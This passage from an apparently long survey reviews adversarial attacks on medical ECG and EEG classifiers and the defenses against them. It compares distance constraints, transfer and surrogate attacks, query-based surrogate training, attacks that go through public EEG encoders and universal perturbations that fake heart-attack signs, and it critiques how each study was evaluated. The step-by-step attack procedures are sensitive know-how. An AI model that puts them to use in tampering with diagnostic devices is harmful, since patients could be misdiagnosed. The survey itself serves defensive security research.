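C(i, j) = |xᵢ − x′ⱼ| + min{C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)}

The last cell holds the distance. For the delayed beat, the second zero in the original matches two zeros in the delayed version, the samples 1, 5 and 1 match their copies, and the original's two final zeros both match the delayed version's last zero. Every difference is zero, so the distance is zero.

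| Altered heartbeat | L-infinity | L2 | Time warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same beat, one sample late | 4 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Peak lowered from 5 to 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Flat line, no beat | 5 | 5.2 | 7 |

Under L2 distance, a flat line is closer to the original beat than the same beat delayed by one sample. Dynamic time warping ranks the delayed beat as closer, and a person would probably agree.

In *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) built an attack that limits the dynamic time warping distance between the original and perturbed series. Finding the best matching between the two series at every step of the search would be slow, so they pick one matching at random and keep it. The distance along a fixed matching is never smaller than the time-warping distance, so a perturbation that keeps the fixed-matching distance within the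 limit also keeps the time-warping distance within it. With white-box access, the attack made models predict the attacker's chosen class for every input in five datasets.

They also argue that an L2 budget can allow perturbations that change a series's true class. In one dataset, some series from different classes were at most 2 apart in L2 distance, while FGSM and PGD needed a budget of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of inputs. This shows that the budget was large, but a perturbation of that size need not move the series toward the other class.

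Their main theorem shows that, for the same limit, time warping permits every change that squared L2 distance permits, and others besides, so the theorem does not support time warping as a remedy. This is because L2 uses one fixed matching of time points, while time warping uses whichever matching gives the smallest distance. An altered series that has drifted into another class within the L2 limit is therefore also allowed under time warping. A tighter limit might exclude it, but the theorem does not establish where that limit should be.

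Time-warping distance also fails to measure some changes that matter to a cardiologist. The distance between a regular rhythm, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, and an irregular one, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, is zero, although irregular spacing between beats is a main sign of atrial fibrillation. Belkhouja and colleagues rule out the most extreme matchings, but a beat can still move a moderate distance in time without increasing the time-warping distance. In related work, they instead limit how much a series' statistical features can change.

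Time warping also did not hide an attack well in practice. When Chen and colleagues tried a version of it on an ECG, the altered signal had suspicious spikes. It looked worse than signals altered using the smoothness measure and L2 combined, but better than those altered using L2 alone.

### Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance treats a series as material spread along the time axis and measures the work needed to rearrange one series into another, as the amount moved times the distance. For two series x and x′, Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, calculate it from running totals:

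W = Σᵢ |(x₁ + … + xᵢ) − (x′₁ + … + x′ᵢ)|

The running totals are 0, 0, 1, 6, 7, 7, 7 for the original heartbeat and 0, 0, 0, 1, 6, 7, 7 for the delayed one. The differences add up to 7, because seven units have moved by one sample. A delay of two samples gives 14. Unlike the time-warping distance, this distance grows with the delay.

The formula comes from comparing probability distributions, which are never negative and always have the same total. ECG values can be negative, and their totals vary between recordings. For a recording of 160 samples, the formula gives 160 for raising the first sample by one unit and only 1 for raising the last by the same amount, unless the attack also keeps the total fixed.

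Wang, Xiong and Lou's attack takes an ordinary gradient step, clips the result to an L-infinity budget, and then moves it inside the Wasserstein limit. They tested it on ECG excerpts of 96 to 160 samples from three collections, where the best attack success rates were 100%, 62% and 74%. The first collection has five classes, so an attacker who accepts any wrong answer has more ways to succeed. In the third, the two classes are two dates on which one 67-year-old man's ECG was recorded, so an error there is not a wrong diagnosis.

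The researchers report that their Wasserstein attack usually beat ordinary PGD at the same scale. To match the scale, they set PGD's L-infinity budget to the largest change in any of the Wasserstein examples. All of those examples were therefore within PGD's budget, so its lower success rate reflects a poor search and doesn't show that Wasserstein distance is the better constraint. Their only evidence that the altered ECGs look more natural is a set of plotted examples.

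### Fast changes or slow ones

The constraints can rank the same perturbations in opposite orders. The table compares three eight-sample perturbations with the same L-infinity and L2 size. The smoothness score, taken from Chen and colleagues, is the variance of the differences between neighboring samples.

| Perturbation | L-infinity | L2 | Smoothness score | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1 | 1 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4 |
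| +1, +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 16 |
| +1 throughout | 1 | 2.8 | 0 | 36 |

An attacker who minimizes the smoothness score will choose slow changes, and one who minimizes Wasserstein distance will choose a fast zigzag.

Researchers also disagree about whether people notice slow or fast changes more easily. In *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification*, Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) consider slow changes easier to see because they shift the level of the line. Their attack finds the short stretch of the series that best separates the classes and concentrates the perturbation there, using a tenth of the strength elsewhere. It then removes the perturbation's slow components with a discrete cosine transform, which splits a series into waves of different frequencies.

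At a similar success rate, the perturbations were about 17.4% smaller in L2. This is a weak test of the idea because fast and slow changes of equal size have the same L2 norm. Another problem with the method is that, on a clinical ECG, a filter that keeps only 0.5 to 40 Hz, like the one Ugwuabonyi and Perkins use, would remove the fastest part of the perturbation before it reached the model.

### SCAR and the 10-microvolt limit

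Jia and Liao's SCAR attack, from December 2025, searches for a universal perturbation of 12-lead ECGs. They argue that the usual limit of 10 microvolts is too tight for this, because heartbeats vary so much between people that a single perturbation of that size cannot fool a model on most of them. They also say that clinicians dismiss fast jitter as a technical fault.

The point about clinicians is doubtful at 10 microvolts, which is a tenth of a millimeter on standard ECG paper. Jia and Liao themselves describe such an attack as invisible. The point about universal perturbations is more plausible, but they give no success rate for one at 10 microvolts. The smallest limit they tested was 20 microvolts, and it applied only to five of the six chest leads. The limit for the other leads stayed at 100 microvolts.

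SCAR limits the perturbation to 100 microvolts in the limb leads and the first chest lead, and to 200 microvolts in the other chest leads. It also keeps the perturbation below 15 Hz and smooths each gradient over about 50 milliseconds during the search. A reader can see the resulting waves but might mistake them for part of the heartbeat.

On the network used to build it, SCAR's perturbation succeeded on 82.5% of recordings, compared with 80.3% for an attack with the same limits that filtered the perturbation only after the search. On two other ECG collections, SCAR succeeded on 29.2% and 35.4% of recordings, about four points more than the comparison attack. On a network that combines convolution with a Transformer, SCAR did worse than the comparison attack, at 31.0% against 34.8%. Jia and Liao report a success rate above 90% at the same 200-microvolt setting in the test they used to choose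 it, and they do not explain the difference from 82.5%.

SCAR did not target a particular diagnosis, but 90.2% of its successful attacks produced a diagnosis of myocardial infarction, a heart attack. Jia and Liao attribute this to the shape of the waves, which can raise the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave. The limits are consistent with this explanation, since doctors diagnose this type of heart attack from a rise of about 100 microvolts in most leads and 150 to 250 microvolts in the second and third chest leads, depending on age and sex.

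A universal perturbation is the same for every patient, so it can't follow the timing of each patient's heartbeats. A wave that lifts the ST segment in one beat may fall on the flat line before the next beat. A cardiologist who compared neighboring beats could notice this, but the published example of a false ST elevation doesn't show how often this would happen.

Jia and Liao write that cardiologists confirmed that changes below the 200-microvolt limit look like plausible disease without visible artifacts. They don't report how many cardiologists took part, what procedure they followed or what the results were. They also say that a limit of 5 Hz makes the perturbation visually indistinguishable from the original, again without giving any numbers. No published measurement supports SCAR's central claim that it would fool a clinician.

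### Anomaly detectors and plausible values

A detector compares a recording with many others, so a small change is not always the safest one. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *TSFool*, proposed a measure called the camouflage coefficient:

(distance to the center of the true class ÷ spread of that class) ÷ (distance to the center of the wrong class ÷ spread of that class)

If an altered recording lies 3 units from the center of its true class and 6 from the center of the wrong one, and both classes have a spread of 2, the coefficient is (3 ÷ 2) ÷ (6 ÷ 2), or 0.5. When the coefficient is above 1, the recording resembles the wrong class more than its own, and the attack "somewhat fails" because the model's answer is no longer surprising.

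The coefficient averaged 1.08 for FGSM, 0.99 for PGD and 0.81 for *TSFool* over ten datasets, though *TSFool* reached 1.13 on one of them. Many of the altered recordings that published studies count as successful attacks may therefore have actually moved toward the wrong class.

The researchers then ran four anomaly detectors on the altered series. The detectors caught 49% to 71% of the series altered by PGD, but only 8% to 32% of those altered by *TSFool*. An older attack that minimizes L2 distance did almost as well as *TSFool*, at 7% to 34%. But at most 28% of the detectors' alarms were correct for any attack, so getting past them is weak evidence of stealth.

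Vital signs need a different constraint, because a single number has no shape. In *Patient-Specific Spatio-Temporal False Data Injection Attack Detection for IoMT*, Alkhammash, Ghaleb and colleagues (2026) simulated five attacks that change several sensors' readings, either gradually or abruptly, while keeping them within plausible ranges. Because those ranges have to be wide enough for everyone, a heart rate of 95 beats per minute would pass even for a patient whose resting rate is normally 55.

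Keeping an attack within physiological limits hides it only from a check that uses the same limits. The detector built by Alkhammash and colleagues instead learns one patient's normal pattern, including how the sensors move together. It reached an F1 score of 94.3% and raised false alarms on 3.6% of normal data, compared with 35.1% for a general-purpose detector. The data came from a single monitored person, so the result may not hold for others. Alkhammash and colleagues also cite research on power grids, in which an attacker who knows the system's model can invent readings that agree with it.

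### How few studies test readers

Only a few attack studies have shown people altered recordings, and the tasks differed. Han and colleagues asked two clinicians to look for the altered ECG, while Chen and colleagues asked three cardiologists to name the rhythm.

Wang, Du and colleagues asked 65 volunteers whether an altered ECG fitted better with recordings of its true class or of the wrong class. The volunteers chose the true class in 57% of 455 answers and the wrong class in 36%. In a direct comparison, they preferred *TSFool*'s version over PGD's in 87% of answers. A perturbation can thus be less noticeable than PGD's and still lead people to place the recording in the wrong class.

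None of these tests matches ordinary practice, in which a clinician reads a single ECG and does not expect tampering. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* does not report testing whether a specialist would notice its injected beats.

Studies unrelated to attacks show that larger tests are feasible. For *ECG-RSI* (2026), two physicians independently scored 240 edited ECGs, 40 for each of six kinds of edit, such as a change in heart rate or QRS duration. They judged the shape of the waves before learning what the edit was meant to do. They found the shape consistent in 86% of cases and agreed with each other well beyond chance (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). An attack study could use the same design, with unaltered recordings mixed in.

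*Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder* describes a test closer to the attacker's problem. Three cardiologists each sorted 50 ECGs into real and computer-generated, and were right 52%, 44% and 44% of the time, about as often as by guessing. With only 50 recordings per cardiologist, the test could have missed a modest ability to tell them apart. Still, an attacker who can replace a file may not need a small perturbation, because a generated recording could look just as real.

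### Adversarial example or forged recording

An adversarial example keeps its true label, but when a perturbation imitates disease, it is unclear whether that label describes the patient or what an expert would see in the trace. If it describes the patient, SCAR's recordings are adversarial examples, since the patient has not had a heart attack. If it describes the expert's reading and a cardiologist would also see a heart attack, the model has classified the trace correctly and the recording is a forgery, like another patient's ECG filed under the wrong name.

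The defense that can work depends on whether the altered recording is an adversarial example or a convincing forgery. A more robust classifier can resist an adversarial example because the correct answer is still visible in the signal, but it cannot recover a normal rhythm from a convincing forgery. The hospital would need to compare the recording with the patient's earlier ones, repeat it on another device or prove that nobody had changed the file. Doctors would eventually catch a forged heart attack through blood tests, but they often begin treating this type of heart attack before the results arrive.

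Jia and Liao say that SCAR's recordings could deceive a cardiologist, and they also train a network on them to tell real disease from forgery. If the false ST elevation looks exactly like a real one, a network trained to ignore it may also ignore real heart attacks. A network that can learn the difference must be using some sign in the forgery, which a cardiologist might also learn to see.

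## Whether an attack transfers to another model

A hospital or manufacturer usually keeps its model's parameters secret, so an outsider has to build the perturbation on a surrogate model and try it on the target. Wu and colleagues call this black-box setting the most realistic one. Most of the high success rates for ECG and EEG attacks were obtained with white-box access, so how far they apply to an outsider depends on how well the attacks transfer.

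### Why perturbations carry over

The simple ECG detector with 9,000 weights shows how transfer works. With weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.01, FGSM moves its score by 0.9. An outsider trains a second detector and applies FGSM to that one. Where the two detectors' weights have the same sign, the perturbation raises the target's score by 0.0001 per sample. Where the signs differ, it lowers the score by the same amount. If the signs match at a share a of the samples, the target's score moves by

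0.9 × (2a − 1)

| Share of matching signs | Shift in the target's score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 |
| 80% | 0.54 |
| 70% | 0.36 |
| 50% (chance) | 0 |

A recording that scored −0.5 changes class only if more than about 78% of the signs match between the two detectors. The signs tend to match when both detectors were trained on the same task with similar recordings, because they learn many of the same features.

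An attack transfers less well when the two models receive the signal differently. A noise filter or a lower sampling rate in the target's software can remove a perturbation's fast changes. An attacker can't use a surrogate trained on a smartwatch's single lead to work out how to alter the other 11 leads of a hospital ECG. A surrogate trained on different patients may also have learned different features from the target. Some defenses, such as the ensemble of networks proposed in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, try to reduce the overlap between models' features.

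### The same training data, a different network

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019), Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues ran an early test of transfer on 85 public datasets, ranging from ECGs to engine noise and the light spectra of coffee beans. They built perturbations with a budget of 0.1 on a residual network (ResNet), then gave the altered series to a fully convolutional network trained on the same data. The table shows the average fall in accuracy.

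| Attack | ResNet, used to build the perturbation | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 43.2% | 38.2% |
| Basic iterative method, similar to PGD | 56.9% | 42.8% |

Most of the damage transferred to the second network. The repeated-step attack outperformed FGSM by 13.7 points on the ResNet but by only 4.6 on the second network, probably because the extra steps fit the perturbation to details of the ResNet that the second network does not share.

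This was an easy test of transfer, since both networks use convolution and were trained on the same data. An outsider attacking a hospital model would normally have neither advantage. The averages also cover all 85 datasets, so they don't show how well the ECG attacks transferred.

### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

An attacker without the training data can create a substitute for it by submitting recordings to the target and noting the answers. This can take thousands of queries. Jiang, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Active Learning for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, reduced the number by choosing each query more carefully:

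1. The attacker submits EEG trials from a few people to the target and trains a first surrogate on its answers.
2. The attacker picks two trials from different classes and repeatedly halves the distance between them, using the surrogate to check which side of the class boundary each midpoint falls on. Ten halvings shrink the gap to about a thousandth.
3. The attacker creates a new trial near the final midpoint, moved sideways so that the queries spread out along the boundary.
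4. The attacker submits the new trials to the target and retrains the surrogate on the answers.

Testing a trial far from the boundary on the target wastes a query, because the surrogate can already predict the answer. The attack does the halving on the surrogate, so that step uses no queries to the target.

The researchers tested the attack on P300, error-related negativity and motor imagery data, using the same three networks as their group's other EEG studies. For the error-related task, they trained each target on data from 14 people and gave the attacker recordings from the other two. The table shows the target's balanced accuracy, averaged over 120 ways of dividing the 16 people. Guessing would give 50%.

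| Target | No attack | EEGNet surrogate | DeepCNN surrogate | ShallowCNN surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 72.9% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 71.1% |
| DeepCNN | 72.7% | 55.1% | 53.3% | 70.9% |
| ShallowCNN | 71.5% | 70.5% | 69.3% | 59.4% |

Attacks transferred well between EEGNet and DeepCNN but barely transferred to or from ShallowCNN. On motor imagery, however, ShallowCNN was the best surrogate for DeepCNN, and attacks built on it lowered DeepCNN's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.5%. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design therefore cannot pick a good surrogate from the network type alone.

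With EEGNet as both surrogate and target on P300, the newer method did about as much damage with 3,000 queries as the older method did with 6,200. Jiang and colleagues also report a 13-point advantage in plain accuracy on P300 after 400 queries, with a DeepCNN surrogate and an EEGNet target. In balanced accuracy, the advantage was about five points.

The attacker in these experiments could submit artificial trials directly to the classifier and see the class it assigned to each one. A speller that shows only the finished letter would give an attacker much less information. The surrogate's recordings also came from the same experiments as the target's and were preprocessed identically.

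### From a public encoder to private models

An attacker who can't query a model may still be able to attack it if its developer started from a public model. Several research groups have released EEG foundation models, whose main part is an encoder, a network that turns a recording into a list of numbers called features. A hospital could download an encoder, add a classifier for its own task and keep the resulting model private. *SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, August 2026) tested whether the public encoder is enough to attack such a model.

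The encoder has no classes, so the attacker needs a stand-in for the missing classifier. The attacker collects a small reference set, by default 20 labeled recordings per class for the same task, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the reference recordings through the encoder and collect their features.
2. Rescale the features so that directions in which recordings of the same class vary widely count for less.
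3. Average the rescaled features of each class to get a prototype.
4. Measure the similarity s between a new recording and each prototype, on a scale from −1 to 1, and calculate the loss for the true class y as −log(exp(s_y) / Σ exp(s_c)), where the sum covers all classes c.
5. Apply FGSM through the encoder to raise that loss.

If a left-hand trial has a similarity of 0.8 to the left-hand prototype and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the other three prototypes, the formula gives "left hand" a probability of 38%. The attack lowers this probability by moving the recording away from its own prototype and toward the others.

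Twenty recordings per class give poor estimates of the variation, so when rescaling, the researchers move each variance 40% of the way toward the average. Variances of 9 and 1, for example, become 7.4 and 2.6. This keeps a direction whose variance is tiny by chance from dominating the comparison.

The experiments covered motor imagery in nine people, emotion recognition in 15 and seizure detection in 23. The researchers built the private models either by training only a new last layer on a fixed encoder or by retraining the whole network. The table gives balanced accuracy on people left out of the target's training, averaged over three general-purpose encoders (LaBraM, Neuro-GPT and CBraMod). The perturbation budget was 0.1 times the signal's standard deviation. The task-agnostic attack is an older method that disturbs the encoder's features without using class labels.

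| Task (guessing) | Training | No attack | Random noise | Task-agnostic attack | SW-ProxyCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery (25%) | Last layer | 45% | 45% | 41% | 18% |
| Motor imagery (25%) | Whole network | 54% | 53% | 52% | 41% |
| Emotion (33%) | Last layer | 51% | 48% | 43% | 31% |
| Emotion (33%) | Whole network | 54% | 52% | 51% | 47% |
| Seizures (50%) | Last layer | 58% | 59% | 57% | 24% |
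| Seizures (50%) | Whole network | 62% | 62% | 62% | 55% |

Averaged over tests that included people whose recordings also appeared in training, SW-ProxyCE lowered accuracy by 22.9 points, compared with 5.9 for the task-agnostic attack. Retraining the whole network cut the average accuracy loss from 31.8 points to 14.0 because it moves the private model away from the public one. Models built on MIRepNet, an encoder made specifically for motor imagery, were more vulnerable than those built on general-purpose encoders, losing 44 to 60 points even after full retraining.

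The seizure results matter most for medicine, but the targeted detectors were weak, with balanced accuracies of only 54% to 68% on new patients before any attack. The best two had been fully retrained on data from the same patients they were tested on. The attack lowered one from 86% to 63% and the other only from 82% to 77%.

The attack also worked, though less well, when Cong and colleagues used reference recordings from a different motor imagery dataset, collected from one outside person with other equipment and another electrode layout. With 74 references per class, it lowered accuracy by 16.7 points on average. References from the target's own dataset lowered accuracy by 20.1 points with only 20 per class and by 30.3 points with 100.

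The method needs the true label of each trial it attacks, which would be hard to get during live use. Like other FGSM attacks on EEG, it also needs the complete trial. It therefore suits stored recordings better, such as an EEG awaiting a seizure diagnosis, if the attacker knows or can guess what the recording shows.

### Attacking a model that has no gradient

A 2026 preprint on wearable heart monitors, *Beyond Input Stability*, reports a transfer attack on a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. The study used 87,906 heartbeats from MIT-BIH, a public arrhythmia collection. The forest's recall, the share of arrhythmias it caught, fell from 96.2% without an attack to 50.9% under FGSM and 45.3% under an attack built on a surrogate model.

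The FGSM figure is puzzling because a random forest has no useful gradient. Its decision trees split on thresholds, such as whether the QRS complex lasts longer than 120 milliseconds. Lengthening the complex from 100 to 101 milliseconds doesn't cross that threshold, so the gradient is zero and FGSM would leave the recording unchanged. The preprint's abstract doesn't give the gradient's source, but it most likely came from a neural network or another differentiable model trained on the same task. If so, both figures measure transfer, and neither shows how much damage a white-box attack could do. The results fit this explanation, because an attack with direct access to the model would normally do more damage than a surrogate attack, but FGSM did slightly less.

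The abstract also gives no budget, so the fall in recall can't be compared with results from other ECG attacks. The fall does support the preprint's narrower conclusion that keeping a model secret is not a sufficient defense. *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2019) had already described attacks that fooled another kind of non-neural model, which gives a series the label of the most similar stored example under dynamic time warping. The black-box attacks on that model needed larger changes than those on a convolutional network.

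### Generators are not surrogates

A generator is a network that an attacker trains to produce perturbations. Once trained, it needs no gradients from the target, which makes each attack fast. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, trained generators against recurrent, convolutional and Transformer classifiers. They report that the generators still worked when their architecture differed from the target's, and take this as support for black-box use.

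The results do not show whether the attacks transfer to another model, because each generator was trained on the gradients of the classifier it later attacked. A Transformer generator that fools a recurrent network, for example, has already learned from that network. In a second version, the generator imitates stored perturbations, but those also came from the target's gradients. The results table gives the best generator for each target and includes no test on a classifier that the generator had not trained against.

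*GENADA* provides no measured evidence of transfer between models. It also used no clinical data. Its three datasets covered household electricity use, hand movements and strawberry purees. Its budgets of 0.3 to 0.4 were three to four times the 0.1 that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used.

### Architectures, datasets, patients and devices

A hospital's model could differ from an attacker's surrogate in all these ways at once, but most experiments change only one or two of them.

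| What differs | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Network architecture | General time series, EEG, ECG | From most of the damage carrying over to almost none |
| People who supplied the training data | EEG | The attack by Jiang and colleagues worked with data from one or two other people |
| Person under attack | EEG spellers | Templates for one person failed on others with P300 but usually worked with flickering characters |
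| Whole dataset | ECG, EEG | Weaker, but still effective |
| Recording device alone | None of these studies | Unknown |
| Preprocessing or sampling rate alone | None of these studies | Unknown |

SCAR, the universal perturbation that Jia and Liao built for ECGs, succeeded much less often on two other collections than on its source data. Transfer also depended on which collection the perturbation was built on. One built on Chapman-Shaoxing succeeded on only 8.4% of recordings from CPSC2018. Jia and Liao attribute this to noise in the Chapman-Shaoxing ECGs, which may have made the surrogate model ignore small fluctuations and rely on the overall shape of the heartbeat. An attacker with only noisy recordings might therefore build a surrogate that is poor for attacking other models, even if it is itself hard to fool.

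*ConformalShift* tests a weaker kind of transfer, in which only the attack's settings carry over. The researchers used one ECG collection to choose the settings for a reordering attack and reused them on another, where the attack suppressed five of 15 selected beats for each of two classifiers. Random reorderings suppressed about 5%. The attacker still worked out a new order for every beat by replaying the monitor's update rules.

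Testing an attack on a different dataset usually changes the patients, the equipment and the labeling rules together, so it can't show which difference weakens the attack. Researchers could isolate the effect of the device by recording the same patients on two devices at the same time, then building a perturbation on one device's recordings and testing it on the other's.

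## Adversarial training, model design and detection

A manufacturer can make a model harder to fool by training it on attacked recordings, changing its design, or adding a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. Researchers have tested such defenses on ECG, EEG and forecasting models, but none of those described here comes with a proof of robustness for the whole model. A perturbation built for an unprotected model often fails on a protected one, but an attacker who knows about the defense may still succeed, so the value of each test depends on what its attacker knew.

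### Training on attacked recordings

Adversarial training runs an attack at every step of training. It looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

PGD approximates the inner maximum, which is the most damaging perturbation within the budget. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed recordings. At each step, PGD perturbs a batch of recordings to fool the current network, and the network's parameters are then updated to reduce its errors on them. The next step needs new perturbations because the network has changed.

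Adversarial training is slow. With ten PGD steps, each update needs ten extra gradient calculations, or roughly 11 times the usual computation. Jia and Liao, who propose a different defense, call adversarial training effective but computationally demanding.

Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on clean recordings. Suppose ECG samples are on average 0.005 higher in atrial fibrillation than in a normal rhythm, and each sample varies randomly by about 0.2. A single sample is almost useless for telling the two apart, but the average of 9,000 samples varies by only 0.002, so a detector that uses the average gets 88% of clean recordings right. An attacker who can change each sample by up to 0.01 can shift the average by twice the difference between the classes, which makes the detector get almost everything wrong. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore the average, so the network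 becomes less accurate on clean recordings, where the average is useful.

Wiedeman and Wang (2024) measured this loss in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*. They trained groups of three networks for about six hours per network, then trained each network adversarially for two more hours. The table shows accuracy before and after the adversarial training. The attack budget was 10 units on the single-lead ECGs and 0.025 on the 12-lead ECGs, which they scaled to run from −1 to 1.

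| Data | Clean recordings | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| Single-lead ECGs, four classes | 83.8% → 83.4% | 66.8% → 78.6% |
| 12-lead ECGs, nine classes | 80.3% → 58.4% | 33.0% → 40.4% |

On the 12-lead ECGs, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 22 points on clean recordings and raised it by only seven under attack. At this budget, it would raise overall accuracy only if an attacker altered at least about three quarters of all recordings. Wiedeman and Wang suspect that their networks were too small to learn both robust and fragile features, and that 12-lead data would need much larger networks.

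### Attacking the defended network itself

Shao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*, tested several defenses against two attacks. The first used Han and colleagues' method to build smooth perturbations on an undefended network, and the second built them on the defended network itself. All the networks had the same 13-layer design and classified about 86% of clean single-lead ECGs correctly.

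| Defense | Accuracy, attack built on an undefended network | Accuracy, attack built on the defended network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.8% | 42.2% |
| Defensive distillation | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| Penalty on large relative changes in the scores | 83.6% | 73.4% |
| Adversarial training | 85.5% | 80.4% |
| Adversarial distillation training | 86.3% | 82.7% |

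Defensive distillation trains a second network on the first network's probabilities instead of the original labels. If the first network classifies a recording as 70% normal and 30% atrial fibrillation, the second network is trained on both numbers, so it also learns which classes resemble each other. Shao and colleagues' method adds smooth adversarial examples to the training of both networks. It beat plain adversarial training by about two points against the second attacker, but requires training two networks in sequence.

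The penalty on large gradients seemed to help against the first attacker but was useless against the second. A defense can fail in this way if it makes the gradient harder to use without moving the boundary between the classes. For example, the simple ECG detector described earlier reports atrial fibrillation when a recording's score is above zero, and FGSM moves one recording's score from −0.5 to +0.4. The detector converts the score to a probability of atrial fibrillation, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Suppose the manufacturer multiplies the score by 100 before this conversion. The detector's answers stay the same, but the probability for the original recording drops to about 10⁻²², which a computer can round to zero along with the loss and its gradient. FGSM then has no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the multiplication can use the gradient of the original score instead, and that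 score reaches +0.4 as before.

An attacker can also get around a defense that hides the model's gradient by building the perturbation on a surrogate model or by estimating the gradient from queries. Wiedeman and Wang note that early defenses of this kind stopped only weak attackers.

Shao and colleagues' comparison is one of the more informative ones because it includes a direct attack, but it had limits. When they raised the PGD budget from 5 to 25 units, accuracy stopped falling partway, although a large enough budget should defeat any network. Their attack took 20 steps of 1 unit, so it could not have used the full 25 units. They also tested a black-box attack, but only with examples built on undefended networks, because a black-box attack run on the defended network itself succeeds by construction. They did not report how large a perturbation that attack needed, which would have been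 the useful measure.

### Limiting how far a change can spread

Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, changed the network's design as well as its training. They built its last layers from units that calculate

u = max |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b

where x is the input and w and b are learned. For x = (3, 5), w = (1, 4) and b = 0, the differences are 2 and 1, so the output is 2. If each input changes by at most 0.1, the output also changes by at most 0.1. In mathematical terms, the unit has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A unit that adds up weighted inputs has no such limit, and many small changes can accumulate in it. But the limit covers only the last layers, and the convolutional layers before them can still turn a tiny change in the ECG into a large change in x.

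The second design change is to those earlier layers, which produce 512 channels, one per learned filter. Attacked recordings strongly activated channels that clean recordings rarely activated. A small extra classifier learns how much each channel matters for each class, and the network rescales the channels accordingly. The researchers also used a form of adversarial training.

Their headline result of 91.03% on single heartbeats combines clean accuracy with the average accuracy over a range of attack budgets, so it is not accuracy under attack alone. The paper gives 0.3 as the top of that range, but the published accuracies produce 91.03% only if the range ends at 0.1. Accuracy was 92.4% without an attack, and under PGD it fell to 85.3% at a budget of 0.1, 53.3% at 0.2 and 23.2% at 0.3.

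The results on 12-lead ECGs suggest that some of the attacks were too weak. At a budget of 0.01, PGD left accuracy at its clean level of 84.9%. A variant of PGD that carries part of each step's direction into the next cut accuracy to 61.3% at the same budget. Under the smooth attack, accuracy rose slightly as the budget grew. The new layers may be hiding gradients. In the example above, the output depends only on the first input, so the gradient for the second is zero and a gradient-based attacker learns nothing about it. Chen, Si and colleagues attacked the finished network with full access, but did not design an attack for these layers.

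### Networks that make different mistakes

Wiedeman and Wang compared adversarial training with their own defense, which combines three networks that rely on different features, so that a perturbation that fools one is less likely to fool the others. After training the first network, they penalized each later one when its features could be predicted from those of the earlier networks. This added about ten minutes of training per network. They also fed the second and third networks different frequency bands of the ECG.

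The attack had full access to all three networks and targeted them in turn, one per step. Even an ordinary group of three gave some protection on single-lead ECGs, with 68.9% accuracy under the smooth attack at 10 units. At 50 units, accuracy fell to 3.3%. Training the networks to use different features raised accuracy at 50 units to 12.1%, but did not help on 12-lead ECGs.

The defense was more useful for recognizing doubtful answers. The score for doubt is

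entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the single predictions

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If one network gives atrial fibrillation a probability of 1 and two give a normal rhythm a probability of 1, each prediction has an entropy of zero, but their average has an entropy of 0.64. The score is the difference, 0.64. If all three give a normal rhythm a probability of 0.6, the score is zero. The score therefore measures disagreement between the networks, and a hospital could send recordings with high scores to a clinician.

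Wiedeman and Wang counted a result as good if the ensemble of three networks was right and certain, or wrong and uncertain, and averaged the share of good results over all certainty cutoffs. Under PGD at 50 units, that share rose from 17.5% for ordinary networks to 67.7% with both changes. However, the attack was designed only to make the answers wrong. An attacker who knew about the certainty score could push all three networks toward the same wrong answer, and nobody tested this.

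### Training near the decision boundary

*Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) uses adversarial training to help hospitals that have few recordings to train on. Its model screens children's ECGs for a weakly pumping heart. At each training step, the method perturbs only the 30% of recordings about which the model is least certain. To keep the perturbed ECGs realistic, it uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a recording and rebuilds it, and perturbs the compressed version.

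The full training set had 124,265 ECGs. When the model was trained on a random tenth of them, its AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect test) for the main diagnosis fell from 0.94 to 0.88. Adversarial training brought the small-data model's AUC to within 0.03 of the full-data model's. Among patients with pacemakers, it raised the AUC for the most severe weakness from 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.69 for the full-data model.

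Adversarial training improved results on clean recordings in this study, probably because the perturbed ECGs served as extra training data. The study did not test the finished model against attacks, so "robust" in its title means robust to scarce data.

### Defenses for EEG models

*Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026) tests a small network that classifies EEG spectrograms. Its accuracy was 88.2% on clean inputs and 73.0% under FGSM. In further tests, which appear to use a hardened version of the network, accuracy under FGSM was 99.9% to 100% at perturbation budgets of 0.1 to 0.5.

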